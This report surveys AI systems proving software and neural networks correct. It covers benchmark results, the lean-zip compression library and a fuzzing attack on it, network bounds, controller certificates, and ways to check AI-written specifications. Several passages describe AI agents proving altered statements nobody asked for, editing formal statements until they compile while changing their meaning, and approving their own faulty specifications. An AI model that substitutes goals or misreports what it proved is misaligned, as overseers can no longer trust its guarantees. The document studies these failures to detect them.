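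Dafny's automatic solver gives it an advantage over Lean. Verus programs must respect the limits of machine arithmetic, where a sum can be too large for the computer's number format. Bursuc and colleagues think the Lean figure was low mainly because models had learned Lean from mathematics rather than code. On an older set of 782 Dafny programs that lacked only their invariants and other hints, the best model's score rose from 68 per cent in June 2024 to 89 per cent about a year later.

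The models wrote correct programs far more often than correct proofs. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) scored the two separately on 189 programming tasks in Lean. OpenAI's o3 wrote a correct program for 72.6 per cent of the tasks and a proof for only 4.9 per cent in a single attempt. Letting a model revise its proofs 64 times in response to Lean's error messages raised the best proof score to 20.1 per cent.

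People had supplied the specifications for those proofs. When o3 had to write the specifications itself, it got 52.3 per cent right. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) also tests whether AI systems can write specifications. It uses 161 short exercises from HumanEval, a public collection, and gives the system only a description of each in ordinary language. The system must write a specification, prove it equivalent to one that people wrote, then write a program and prove that the program meets the human specification. No system completed more than one of the 161 tasks in the ten minutes allowed.

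### Success rates in 2026

AI systems have nearly solved the older benchmarks in which people supply the program and the specification. In December 2025 Harmonic reported that its prover Aristotle had scored 96.8 per cent on VERINA's proofs. *Aristotle achieves SOTA 96.8% proof generation on VERINA* (Shanker, 2025) reports that this score consists of 160 proofs and 23 disproofs, in which Aristotle found an input that made the program break its specification. Aristotle left six tasks undecided. Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code* includes an attempt in which Aristotle abandoned a proof and instead disproved the claim with the list 4, 1, 2, 1, 4. A disproof shows developers that either the program or the specification is wrong, but not which.

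Another company, Logical Intelligence, claims that its prover Aleph scores 100 per cent on VERINA. On VeriSoftBench, a set of problems from real software, it claims 94 per cent for Aleph and 69 per cent for Aristotle. Both companies were reporting on their own products.

Sosso and colleagues ran three general-purpose agents on all of CLEVER in a study first titled *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*. The agents used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. They could search Lean's library and read its error messages, and had one to four hours per attempt instead of ten minutes in all.

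| What the AI system had to do in CLEVER | Best in 2025 | Best in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Write a program and proof for a specification that people wrote | 14 of 161 | 72 of the 78 tasks without faults |
| Also write a specification and prove it equivalent to the human one | 1 of 161 | 59 of 161 |
| Write any defensible specification, then a program and proof for it | Not measured | 151 of the 157 feasible tasks |

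The low score in the middle row is mostly due to flaws in CLEVER. The agents judged 80 of the 161 human specifications to be wrong, and CLEVER's developers accepted all of these findings. A common mistake was to write "and" where "if … then" was meant. For example, no program can satisfy "the list is not empty and the result is its largest element" when the list is empty. Another 13 problems had ambiguous descriptions, so a sensible specification could fail to match the human one.

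The 151 in the bottom row may be too high. The agents themselves judged whether a specification was defensible, although the researchers inspected the judgements of Claude, which achieved that score. Writing a program and proving it was also a poor way to find bad specifications, since Claude proved programs correct against 34 of the specifications that the audit found flawed.

Four tasks were impossible because of their fixed parts. One was to find prime numbers in the Fibonacci sequence, where each number is the sum of the two before it. Nobody knows whether the sequence contains infinitely many primes, so nobody can prove that a program looking for the next one will always stop. Another depended on the Collatz conjecture, which is also unproved. Both are ordinary programming exercises, and someone who only ran the programs would not notice the open mathematical problems in them.

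General-purpose agents have also outperformed some specialised models. In a preliminary experiment on 183 sound VERINA tasks, Sosso and colleagues found that Numina-Lean-Agent, which runs on Claude, proved 159, while Kimina-Prover, a model trained to write Lean proofs, proved 34. Kimina-Prover had only one attempt and no feedback from Lean, so the experiment tested the agent's loop of attempts and feedback as much as it tested the models.

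CLEVER's exercises are single functions, and models have probably seen programs that solve them. *AlgoVeri* is a harder test that uses 77 classical algorithms with identical specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean. Google's Gemini-3 Flash solved 40.3 per cent of them in Dafny. Researchers have also begun to work on existing systems. *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* describes an agent that uses Rocq to prove properties of Linux kernel modules.

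### The case of lean-zip

Early in 2026 Kim Morrison, who works with Lean's developers, had Claude convert all of zlib, a widely used C library for compressing data, into Lean with minimal guidance (Clawdbytes, 2026). Ten agents built and proved the result, lean-zip, which passed zlib's existing tests. In *Lean*, a March talk, de Moura (2026) said nobody had expected this to be possible yet.

Senjak (2018) had done something similar by hand, writing a compressor in Coq for Deflate, the format that zlib uses, and proving that decompressing its output gives back the original. The work was a doctoral thesis, and Senjak had difficulties with memory and running time.

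The main theorem about lean-zip is of the same kind. For any data smaller than a gigabyte and any compression level, compressing the data and then decompressing the result returns the original data. A program that only copied the data in both directions would also satisfy this theorem, so other proofs are needed too. Lean-zip includes proofs about Deflate, about Huffman coding (which gives common symbols shorter codes) and about the checksum that detects damaged files.

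But the theorem covers only data that lean-zip compressed itself. Attackers send files that no honest compressor would produce.

kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, describes setting Claude to attack lean-zip in April 2026. kirancodes first removed the theorems and documentation, so that Claude would not give up early on learning that the code was verified. Claude launched 16 fuzzers, programs that feed software endless altered inputs and watch for crashes. They ran for about 19 hours and made more than 105 million attempts. They found no memory faults in lean-zip's own Lean code. Lean probably deserves much of the credit, because it prevents most memory errors in any ordinary program, proved or not. Claude also gave Lean's type system the credit, without knowing that anyone had proved anything about lean-zip.

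The fuzzers did find two other faults. One was in lean-zip's parser for ZIP archives. An archive's header gives the compressed size of each file inside, and lean-zip used this number without comparing it with the size of the archive. A 156-byte archive whose header gave a size of several exabytes made the program request that much memory and crash. Standard unzip software checks the number first. Nobody had written a specification for this parser or proved any theorems about it.

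The more serious fault was in Lean's runtime. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes, and it kept the total in a 64-bit number. If n is the largest number that fits, 2^64 − 1, the total is 2^64 + 23, which wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserved only 23 bytes and copied a file's contents into them, overwriting the memory that followed. Another tiny archive could trigger this. When kirancodes wrote, the fault affected every version of Lean 4 and a fix was pending.

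None of lean-zip's theorems was false. Someone could have specified that the parser must never request more memory than the archive justifies, and an AI system might well have proved that it met this requirement. But no theorem about lean-zip's source code would have exposed the runtime fault. kirancodes compares the outcome with a 2011 study of CompCert, a largely verified C compiler, in which testers found bugs in the unverified front end but none in the verified optimisation passes. An attacker who can see which files have theorems will look for bugs first in the files without them.

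Lean-zip is also small beside the software that AI now writes. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) cites a 100,000-line C compiler that Anthropic's agents wrote in two weeks for under $20,000. In February, de Moura did not think AI could prove it correct yet. The Fermat proof that August was far longer than the compiler, so length alone may no longer be the obstacle. But a correctness theorem for a compiler also needs formal definitions of what C programs and machine instructions do, and someone has to get those right.

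### What still goes wrong

In a benchmark, the AI system receives an otherwise finished file with a gap to fill. Building a proved system from scratch also requires choosing how to represent everything in it, and a poor choice may not cause problems until much later.

In 2025, an engineer at Galois used Claude Code to formalize a 2009 paper about programs that run in parallel. One lemma was that a certain operation is associative, meaning that it doesn't matter how you group the things you combine. The lemma was false because of the data type the engineer had chosen earlier. Fixing it meant replacing the type and rewriting several definitions and proofs. Claude Code did the rewriting, but its first attempt failed and the engineer supervised the second closely.

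The tank example shows how easily this happens. Suppose an AI system stores the water level as a natural number, as in the earlier Lean examples, and later needs the lemma that lowering the level by d metres and then raising it by d metres restores it, or x − d + d = x. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0, and 3 − 5 + 5 is 5 rather than 3. The AI system can add the assumption that d is at most x to this lemma and to everything that uses it. Or it can switch to integers, which allow negative levels, and redo every proof that relied on the level being at least zero.

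Claude Code often got stuck on such changes and kept trying nearly the same thing. The rare mistakes that produced no error caused more trouble. The agent would misunderstand a concept, record the misunderstanding in a comment, and rely on that comment later. Finding and undoing these mistakes took an expert so long that the engineer thought the whole job had probably taken longer than it would have by hand.

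Definitions made up more than 60 per cent of the Lean code. The kernel had checked the theorems, but the engineer was much less confident in the definitions and thought auditing them fully would be arduous.

This was one engineer's experience with an early version of Claude Code. The agents in the Fermat project later repaired false lemmas themselves, but they were working toward a fixed theorem, so a bad definition would eventually have blocked the proof. New software may have no such theorem until someone writes its specification, and that specification may use the bad definition.

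### How software differs from mathematics

Software often needs a long statement of what is to be proved, unlike Fermat's Last Theorem, which has a very short statement and an enormous proof. In one VERINA task, the program removes the element at position k from a list with a single call to a library function, but its specification needs four conditions: k must be a valid position, the result must be one element shorter, everything before k must stay the same, and everything after k must move up by one.

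VERINA's specifications have a median length of four lines, but the longest has 62, while the longest program has only 38. CLEVER's exercises are short, but its developers spent an average of 25 minutes writing each specification and 15 more reviewing it, and half of the specifications still turned out to be wrong.

An AI system that writes software can also change the program to make the proof easier, as Bursuc and colleagues let the models do between attempts. If a fast algorithm is hard to prove correct, the system can switch to a simpler one that meets the same specification but may be slower. People who care about speed therefore have to test for it or put it in the specification.

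Requirements also change. By June 2026, the main theorem about lean-zip no longer had a fixed limit of one gigabyte, according to slides from Lean (2026). The user now sets a maximum output size, and the theorem covers all data up to that size. Such limits are useful because a tiny malicious file can expand until it fills a computer's memory. Even this small change would mean adjusting any proof that used the old theorem.

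A program's proof needs repairs when Lean changes, as a mathematical theorem's does, but also whenever users want the program to do something different. Few benchmarks measure this kind of work. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) uses one of them, Dalek Bench, which requires an AI system to finish and repair proofs in an existing Lean project.

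In the preliminary experiments by Sosso and colleagues, Claude Code sometimes noticed that a statement in the benchmark was false, wrote a corrected version and proved that instead, although nobody had asked it to. This helped the researchers, who wanted to find the benchmark's errors. In a safety project, someone would have to notice that the AI system had proved a different statement, and then decide whether the correction was what people had wanted.

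## Proofs about neural networks and the controllers they produce

Dafny and Lean can prove properties of an ordinary program because someone chose each line for a reason that an invariant can express. A neural network also consists of definite instructions, mostly multiplications and additions, but training determined the numbers in them. A safety proof could be about the network itself, a much smaller controller that training produced, or ordinary code that an AI system has written to replace a network.

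### Bounds through the layers of a network

Network verification checks whether every input in a given set produces an output with a required property. The most studied property is local robustness. For example, a classifier that recognises a stop sign in a photograph should give the same answer for every photograph whose pixels differ from the original by at most a small amount. There are far too many such photographs to test individually, so a verifier passes the whole set through the network at once.

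The simplest way to bound a network's output is to keep a lower and an upper bound for every number in the network and update them layer by layer. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives a small example in which these bounds are too wide. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, which both lie between −2 and 2. The next layer adds them, so the bounds become −4 and 4. But y₁ + y₂ is just 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2. The method treats y₁ and y₂ as independent, but they depend on the same inputs and can't both be 2. The bounds are correct but twice as wide as necessary. If every pair of layers doubled the width, 20 pairs would make the bounds about a million times too wide.

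Better methods write each bound as a formula in the original inputs, so that x₂ cancels. They still lose precision at nonlinear steps such as the commonly used ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If the ReLU's input x lies between −1 and 1, the best straight line above it is (x + 1)/2, which allows a value of 0.5 at x = 0, where the true value is 0. A verifier can remove this error by treating negative and positive x as separate cases, but 50 such neurons would give 2^50 cases, about a million billion. Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case.

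Memory is a problem too. Vorobyov and Ilyushin spread the calculation over several graphics processors, and in one version they saved memory by using simple intervals inside parts of the network. On small networks that recognise handwritten digits, this barely changed the bounds with two layers, but it moved them by up to 5.6 with four layers and up to 792 with six. The bounds were still true, but bounds that loose are unlikely to prove anything.

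Language models are harder still to verify. They are transformers, whose attention layers multiply pairs of numbers that both depend on the input. Suppose q and k both lie between −1 and 1. Then q − k + 1 is an upper bound on their product, but when q = 1 and k = −1 it gives 3, while the true product is −1. Another upper bound, k − q + 1, is exact at that point but gives 3 when q = −1 and k = 1, where the product is again −1. Using both bounds for every product would make the number of cases grow exponentially, so Liu, Zhang and Zhao merge them into a single bound with techniques borrowed from ReLUs in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026). They tested this on ten small models that judge the sentiment of a text, and they describe transformer verification as still at a very early stage.

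Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, verified properties of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, but only one layer at a time. They estimated the range of inputs to each layer separately because existing verifiers can't carry bounds through the whole model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also works at about this scale. No verifier could fix GPT-2's lack of robustness. When Ladner and Althoff replaced one word with a synonym, the model changed its prediction of the next word 21 per cent of the time.

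These results cover only inputs close to particular sentences, but a safety guarantee would have to cover everything a user might type. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that if the set of inputs has no structure to exploit, a verifier that treats the model as a black box may have to try every input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10^47 texts of ten tokens. The paper proposes translating transformers into weighted automata, which are much simpler machines and easier to reason about.

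### Compact Proofs and its limits

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) covered every input, for very small models. They worked out how the network computes its answer and used that explanation to shorten the proof. They trained 151 one-layer transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63, and the models were right 99.92 per cent of the time on average. They then proved a lower bound on each model's accuracy over all 16.8 million possible inputs.

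The models gave each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copied the number that got the most attention. Because of this, a model that is right on certain inputs with at most three different numbers must also be right on the inputs that mix them, so the proof can skip those. Further simplifications reduce the computation the proof needs, but they also lower the accuracy it can guarantee.

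| How the proof works | Arithmetic operations, roughly | Average accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with up to three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also bound parts of the model separately | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also replace some parts with crude approximations | 2 million | 28.3% |

The first shortcut reduces the computation the proof needs by a factor of about four million and lowers the accuracy it can guarantee by less than 5 percentage points. The next one reduces the computation by only a factor of 16 and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by 25 points. Each proof was a written argument that a certain program never overstates a model's accuracy, together with a record of running that program on the model. These were not formal proofs of the kind Lean checks.

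The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise. Their explanation accounts for most of what each part of the model does and leaves a small remainder. In practice the remainders mostly cancel, but unless a proof shows why, it has to allow for the worst case, in which they add up.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), a follow-up, shows how fast the error can grow. It bounds the error after each layer by the error before it times the most the layer can stretch a difference, plus any new error the layer introduces. If each layer can double a difference, an error of 0.01 in the first layer of twelve could be about 20 by the last. The follow-up also builds the proof from a crosscoder, a second network that describes many layers of the first with a single list of features, so nobody has to write a proof by hand for each model. For small language models, the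 resulting bounds were informative within a single layer of one type, called an MLP, but vacuous for the whole model, meaning they guaranteed nothing.

Some people who work on formal methods for AI security now consider proofs about the network itself a dead end, and regard Compact Proofs as roughly a negative result. Their main argument is that proving something about a one-layer model that picks the largest of four numbers takes so much effort that a proof about a frontier model would be infeasible.

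Better AI provers may not solve this. They could look for explanations that people missed, but Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there is no short explanation of why the noise doesn't build up, and then there may be no short proof to find. The sceptics seem to be right at least about guarantees that cover everything a large model does. Proofs about single layers could still help people who audit models.

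### Certificates for learned controllers

A controller for a machine is an easier target than a language model, because its surroundings often come down to a few numbers, such as a drone's position, speed and tilt. The controller can still be a neural network, and the proof doesn't have to explain how that network works. It needs a function V that gives every state a number and meets four conditions:

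- V is at most 1 in every starting state.
- V is at least 1,000 in every unsafe state.
- V is never negative.
- From any safe state, the expected value of V after the next step is no higher than V is now.

The chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most 1 in 1,000. Suppose each run stops if the system becomes unsafe, and let p be the probability that this ever happens. The average final value of V is at least 1,000p, because V is at least 1,000 in the runs that became unsafe and at least zero in the others. But the average was at most 1 at the start and never rose, so 1,000p is at most 1. Mathematicians call a quantity like V a supermartingale. Another example is the money of a gambler who plays only games that are fair or worse. A gambler who starts with £1 has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever holding £1,000.

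Suppose the water tank starts at 5 m, and each minute its level rises half a metre with probability 1/3 or falls half a metre with probability 2/3. Let V be 1 at 5 m and double with every half metre the water rises, so that it reaches 1,024 at 10 m. The expected value of V after one minute is 1/3 × 2V + 2/3 × V/2, which equals V. The chance that the water reaches 10 m before the tank runs dry is therefore at most 1 in 1,024. If the level could start rising again each time the tank emptied, the tank would eventually overflow, and no V could meet the conditions.

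When nothing is random, the same idea gives a barrier certificate, a boundary that the system never crosses from the inside. The 9 m ceiling in the original tank example is such a boundary.

Engineers, or an AI system working for them, usually train V as a second neural network. The training program tests the conditions on sampled states and adjusts V wherever a condition fails. Nobody has to trust this process, because a separate check decides whether V is valid. That check has to cover a continuous space, and even if the conditions hold at a million sampled states, they could still fail at states in between.

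1. Divide the space of states into small boxes.
2. For each box, compute guaranteed bounds on V and on its expected change. This uses the same layer-by-layer methods as for whole networks, which work better here because V is small.
3. If the bounds meet the conditions in every box, V meets them everywhere.
4. Otherwise, split the boxes that failed and try again, or go back and train V further.

The difficulty is the number of boxes. With 20 slices along each dimension, there are 400 boxes in two dimensions, 3.2 million in five and about 10 trillion in ten.

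In *Training with Hard Constraints*, Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026) build the bounds into the training, so V is valid as soon as the training error reaches zero. On a standard random system, they certified a 95 per cent chance of reaching a goal without first becoming unsafe. This took 14 seconds in two dimensions, 71 minutes in four and almost 32 hours in five, even though they split boxes only where necessary. They also trained controllers and certificates together, which took about 23 hours for a three-dimensional model of NASA's XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft.

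For ten dimensions, they replaced the boxes with random samples, and this took less than ten seconds. This guarantee is weaker. With very high confidence, the conditions hold except on a set of states that the sampling would hit at most 0.13 per cent of the time. If there is such a set, the real system could still pass through it often.

*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) also treats zero training error as the proof, but it runs the calculation on whole sets of states, and the computation required grows only polynomially.

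The largest systems with hard guarantees have a special structure. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) certified a network of oscillators with 13,659 dimensions and a traffic network with 1,000. The method needs the system to be monotone, which means starting with more of everything never leaves you with less of anything later. It also requires that if a state is unsafe, every state with more of everything is unsafe too. The worst state in a box of states is then its top corner, so the method checks corners instead of whole boxes.

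The water in a tank is monotone in this sense, but the original tank with its controller is not. With full inflow and nobody drawing water, a level of 8 m rises to 9 m in a minute, but a level of 8.1 m stays where it is because the controller has shut the inlet. Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, so the method may apply to more systems than it first seems.

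Researchers can handle much more complex systems when they don't require hard guarantees. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026), a tutorial, includes learned safety functions for a walking robot with 36 dimensions, city driving with 200, and a robot arm that works from camera images. It still lists formal guarantees among the areas that need improvement. All these certificates depend on the equations or simulator that describe the system, and those may be wrong.

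In *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes both a controller and a certificate as short formulas. Automatic solvers check the certificate's conditions, and a second AI agent tries to prove in Lean any that the solvers cannot prove.

One of their systems is two-dimensional, starts within 0.6 of the origin and must stay out of a disc of radius 1 centred on (2, 2). The model proposed a controller that pushes the system back towards the origin, with the circle of radius 1 around the origin as the boundary. The starting states are inside the circle and the unsafe disc is outside it, so the proof only has to show that the system always moves inwards when it is on the circle. The solvers couldn't settle this condition, which involves a cosine, but the Lean agent proved it on the third attempt.

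This approach verified 81 of 105 systems. Five earlier tools could handle 51 of the 105 and together verified 19, but only 11 of those certificates held up when Cao and colleagues checked the exact conditions without approximations. Their own certificates are exact, but Lean's kernel didn't check all of them. For 253 of the 296 conditions behind the 81 successes, the evidence is a solver's verdict, so trusting the results also means trusting several large solvers.

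### Rewriting what a network knows as code

Cao and colleagues' controllers are formulas that a person can read, even though a neural network wrote them. Tegmark wants to apply this approach much more widely, by having AI systems turn what networks have learned into formally verified code. In a 2025 talk, Tegmark compared this to a scientist who invents a better way to fly a rocket to the space station. We would ask the scientist for the algorithm as code and verify it, instead of having the scientist steer the rocket.

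Proving that a program finds the largest number in a list can be much easier for ordinary code than for a neural network. The transformers in Compact Proofs handle four numbers up to 63, and the best proof that is feasible to compute guarantees 95 per cent accuracy. Dafny verifies the program `Highest` for a list of any length, with three invariants and no errors.

Tegmark conjectures that smarter systems can export a larger share of what they know. He bases this partly on a comparison between cats, which can't write code at all, and people, who can write down a modest fraction of what they know. He also cites AI systems' rising success at proving human-written programs correct and their scores on the harder task of vericoding, and his team is verifying the messaging app Signal. This is good evidence that AI systems can prove code correct. It is weaker evidence for the conjecture because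 it doesn't test the step in doubt, which is getting the knowledge out of the network. In those benchmarks, people had already written down what the program should do, and people wrote Signal.

Gross and colleagues mention work by Michaud and others that automatically extracted programs from recurrent networks, but those networks were tiny, with two dimensions. Ladner and Althoff got less encouraging results when they tested the simplified stand-ins that researchers train to make a language model's inner workings readable. In GPT-2's later layers, the stand-ins differed so much from the real model that Ladner and Althoff doubted whether interpretations of the stand-ins meant anything. Retraining one stand-in reduced the provable gap between it and the model by about 90 per cent, so the method may improve. But a program extracted from an unfaithful stand-in would lack some of what the network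 has learned, and checking the program's proof would not detect the omission.

Perception looks like the hardest case. A colour image of 128 by 128 pixels is a list of 49,152 numbers, and nobody knows how to write a condition on those numbers that holds exactly when the image shows a pedestrian. More intelligence may not solve this, since people are far more intelligent than cats and still can't write down how they recognise a face. So the exportable share may grow for navigation or scheduling without growing much for vision. An AI system could print out a vision network's numbers as a very long program, but proving things about that program would be as hard as proving them about the network.

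The practical alternative is to use a neural network for perception and prove the rest of the system safe by assuming a limit on the network's errors. Suppose a camera and a neural network replace the sensor in the original tank, and their reading is never wrong by more than 1 m. The controller adds water only when the reading is at most 8 m, so the true level is then at most 9 m and can rise to at most 10 m. At higher readings it shuts the inlet, so the level can't rise. The tank never overflows, and the proof is nearly as short as before. But the 1 m limit is an assumption about a neural network, and engineers can only estimate from tests how often glare or a dirty lens would break it.

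## Checking that an AI-written specification says what people meant

A proof checker compares a formal statement with a formal proof, but to check a specification, someone has to compare a formal text with what people want, which isn't formal. Formalizing those wishes would only produce another specification, which could be wrong in the same ways.

Lahiri (2026) concludes in *Intent Formalization* that only the user can settle whether a specification is correct. The paper's example is a request to remove duplicates from a list of integers. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one program keeps a single 2 and another removes both. Each program could have a valid proof against a specification that matches it, and only the user knows which one they wanted.

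Some people think that checking a specification is manageable. Miranda (2026) argues in *Asking the Right Question* that people need to understand only the statement, its definitions and its assumptions, and that checking a translation takes far less work than checking a proof. Miranda concedes that a wrong statement with a valid proof is worse than no proof, presumably because people stop looking for the problem.

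Checking that a formal statement is well formed reveals little about its fidelity, the degree to which it means what its authors meant. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had an agent based on GPT-5.2 translate 227 university-level mathematical statements into Lean. Of these translations, 87.2 per cent compiled, but only 57.7 per cent also passed a check on their meaning. Human reviewers confirmed most of the failures. An agent that edits a statement until it compiles can easily change its meaning. Letting the agent see Lean's error messages raised the share that compiled by 49 percentage points, but 22 of those points were translations that failed the check on meaning.

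### How a specification goes wrong

A specification can be trivially true. One of the agent's translations was supposed to express a condition on every loop in a region, but the Lean version introduced the loop and never mentioned it again, so the condition always held.

A specification can also be too weak. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that computes how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no single step is too high. Its specification requires only that the answer not be negative, so a program that always answers zero would pass.

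A specification can be about the wrong object. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) report in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* that the model DeepSeek-R1, given a logic problem about "a design by Max", wrote a formal statement about designs that Max adores.

Finally, a symbol may not mean what the reader expects. A group of matrices always contains the identity matrix, and the GPT-5.2 agent translated this as a claim about any non-empty set of matrices that is closed under products and inverses. But Lean's library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix, so the set containing only the zero matrix satisfies the assumptions without containing the identity. Three human reviewers scored this translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10. An author can also change a symbol's meaning on purpose, as in the trick that redefines + as multiplication.

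A specification that demands too much is less dangerous than one that demands too little, because correct programs fail to meet it and somebody investigates. But an assumption that is too strong weakens the guarantee.

### A rule that any pump satisfies

Suppose an AI system writes this rule for the water tank: "In every run where the level stays at or below 9.5 m, it is at most 10 m." The rule assumes what the controller was supposed to achieve, even though it looks like the intended limit with a safety margin. Its proof takes one line, because 9.5 is less than 10, and uses nothing about the controller.

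Replacing the controller with a pump that is always on exposes the flaw. If nobody draws water, the level rises from 5 m to 11 m in six minutes. This violates the intended rule that the level never exceeds 10 m, but it satisfies the AI system's rule, which doesn't cover runs that reach 11 m.

The original controller satisfies both rules, so studying it would not have revealed the difference between them. The substitution works because people already know, without reading any Lean, that the pump is unacceptable.

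### Translating back, and how often automatic judges are wrong

A reader who doesn't know Lean can ask for a translation back into ordinary language. *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026) describes a careful version of this.

1. One model receives only the Lean statement, not the original text, and writes down what it means.
2. A second model, from a different developer, compares this with the original and asks whether each implies the other.

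The model that translates the Lean back into natural language must not see the original description, which could bias its translation toward the intended meaning. The original must also come from a source other than the system that wrote the Lean. In one of the projects that this study audited, the formalizing system had written 1,834 of the 1,864 descriptions itself, so comparing the Lean with them mostly tested whether the system's own output was consistent.

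The back-translation of the tank rule would be roughly the sentence quoted above. It makes the rule readable, but somebody still has to notice what is wrong with the rule.

People increasingly use another model to check whether a specification says what was meant. *ReForm* (2025) tested how well several models judge this fidelity, and the best was right 85.8 per cent of the time. That figure depends on the benchmark's labels. *Fyan* (2026) rechecked 300 statements from the same benchmark against a stricter criterion, and 56 of the 150 labelled faithful no longer qualified.

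Zhang and colleagues did better by accepting a translation only if it compiled and two judges from different developers both gave it at least 9 out of 10. This test agreed with the majority of human reviewers in 54 of 59 cases, and people confirmed 44 of the 46 translations it accepted.

Judge models become less useful as translation models improve. GPT-5.2 rejected 54 translations by two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but a closer review attributed only four of those rejections to real translation errors. Claude Opus 5.5 took part in the review, so it was partly judging its own work. However, Lean proofs confirmed some of GPT-5.2's inconsistency by showing that nine pairs of statements it had graded differently were equivalent.

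Suppose a judge rejects 10 per cent of good statements and accepts 10 per cent of bad ones. If 30 per cent of the statements are bad, 79 per cent of those it rejects are actually bad. If only 1 per cent are bad, the figure is 8 per cent, so someone checking the rejections will mostly find nothing wrong and may stop looking carefully.

### Proving equivalence with a reference

If people have already written a trusted version of a specification, a prover can try to prove that it and the AI-written version imply each other. If the prover succeeds, the two versions have the same consequences, even if they are written differently.

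Any two theorems imply each other, so mutual implication alone doesn't show that two statements mean the same thing. Someone who has proved both Fermat's Last Theorem and 2 + 2 = 4 can derive either from the other without using the starting statement. Zhang and colleagues therefore required each proof to use the statement it started from. They certified 113 of 183 pairs as equivalent, including 67 whose statements were written differently. The other 70 remain undecided, because failing to find a proof doesn't show that two statements differ.

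The same problem arises with the tank. The intended rule and the AI system's rule are both true of the original controller, so each implies the other in that case. The prover has to show that the rules are equivalent for every possible controller, and it would fail because a pump that is always on satisfies only one of them.

The human-written reference statements can be wrong too. *ReForm* found errors of meaning in 16.4 per cent of those in miniF2F, a collection of competition problems, and in 38.5 per cent of those in ProofNet, which covers undergraduate mathematics. *Beyond Gold Standards* (2025) gave similar estimates of about 17 and 35 per cent.

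A project with a good reference specification could use it directly. Equivalence proofs are more useful for testing AI systems and for letting a prover work with a more convenient version of a rule that people have already approved.

### Running examples

People often find it easier to judge a case than a rule. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, test AI-written specifications on 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. They extended Verus so that it can run a specification on a concrete case, and they give it four kinds:

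- valid inputs, which it should accept
- invalid inputs, which it should reject
- correct answers, which it should accept
- wrong answers, which it should reject

Many of the cases to reject come from "hacks", inputs that contestants design to break each other's programs, so they reflect programmers' real mistakes much better than random inputs would.

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote a specification that passed every test for 77.8 per cent of the problems. GPT-5.3-Codex did so for 57.8 per cent, but would have scored 76.6 per cent if the tests had included only cases that a specification should accept. Writing a specification was also harder for it than writing the program. It wrote a correct program for 153 of 187 problems where its specification was wrong. When Agarwal and colleagues asked the same model to judge its own specifications, it approved 49 of 191 that the tests had shown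 to be wrong.

For the tank, an engineer could write one record of the level that reads 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 9 and another that reads 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11. The intended rule accepts the first and rejects the second, while the AI system's rule accepts both. Testing only good records would not reveal this difference.

Lahiri describes an easy way to make bad examples, which is to alter the answer in a correct one. A good specification should reject the altered version. This method revealed a flaw in a specification that expert reviewers had labelled strong. The specification was for finding the elements that two lists share. It required every element of the result to be in both lists but didn't require the result to include every shared element, so an empty list always passed.

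### Changing the program

Mutation testing starts from the program instead. A tool makes small changes to it, such as replacing a number or swapping two operations, and uses the verifier to check whether each changed version still meets the specification. If a version passes but behaves differently from the original, the specification allows more than one behaviour. Amaral (*MutDafny*, 2025) applied 40 kinds of change to 794 Dafny programs and found five weak specifications in real projects by examining some of the versions that still passed by hand.

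Silva and colleagues turned this into evidence that anyone can recheck. A certificate of weakness consists of a second program that passes the same specification and an input on which the two programs give different answers. For the ladder, the input is a single rung at height 463 with a maximum step of 1. Dafny accepts both the original program, which answers 462, and a program that always returns zero.

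A certificate of strength is a proof that any two answers the specification allows for the same input must be equal. A small validator, with Dafny, checks both kinds of certificate, so nobody has to trust whoever produced them.

Silva and colleagues certified 3,910 specifications from two benchmarks, 3,323 as weak and 587 as strong. The result contradicted the benchmark's label for 16.3 per cent of them. In one benchmark, people had assigned the labels, and 19 of their 20 errors were weak specifications that they had called strong.

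Two things limit what these certificates can show about fidelity. First, a strong specification may allow exactly one answer, and that answer may be wrong. Second, some specifications should be weak. The tank rule deliberately allows any controller that keeps the water below 10 m, however cautious or risky, so a tool would find many different controllers that pass, and a person has to look through them for one that is unacceptable. This would quickly expose the flaw in the AI system's rule, because the pump that is always on would be among the controllers that pass it.

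Silva and colleagues recount a study of IronFleet, a verified distributed system, in which researchers disabled the code that stops the system from carrying out the same request twice. The damaged version still passed verification because the specification did not require that protection.

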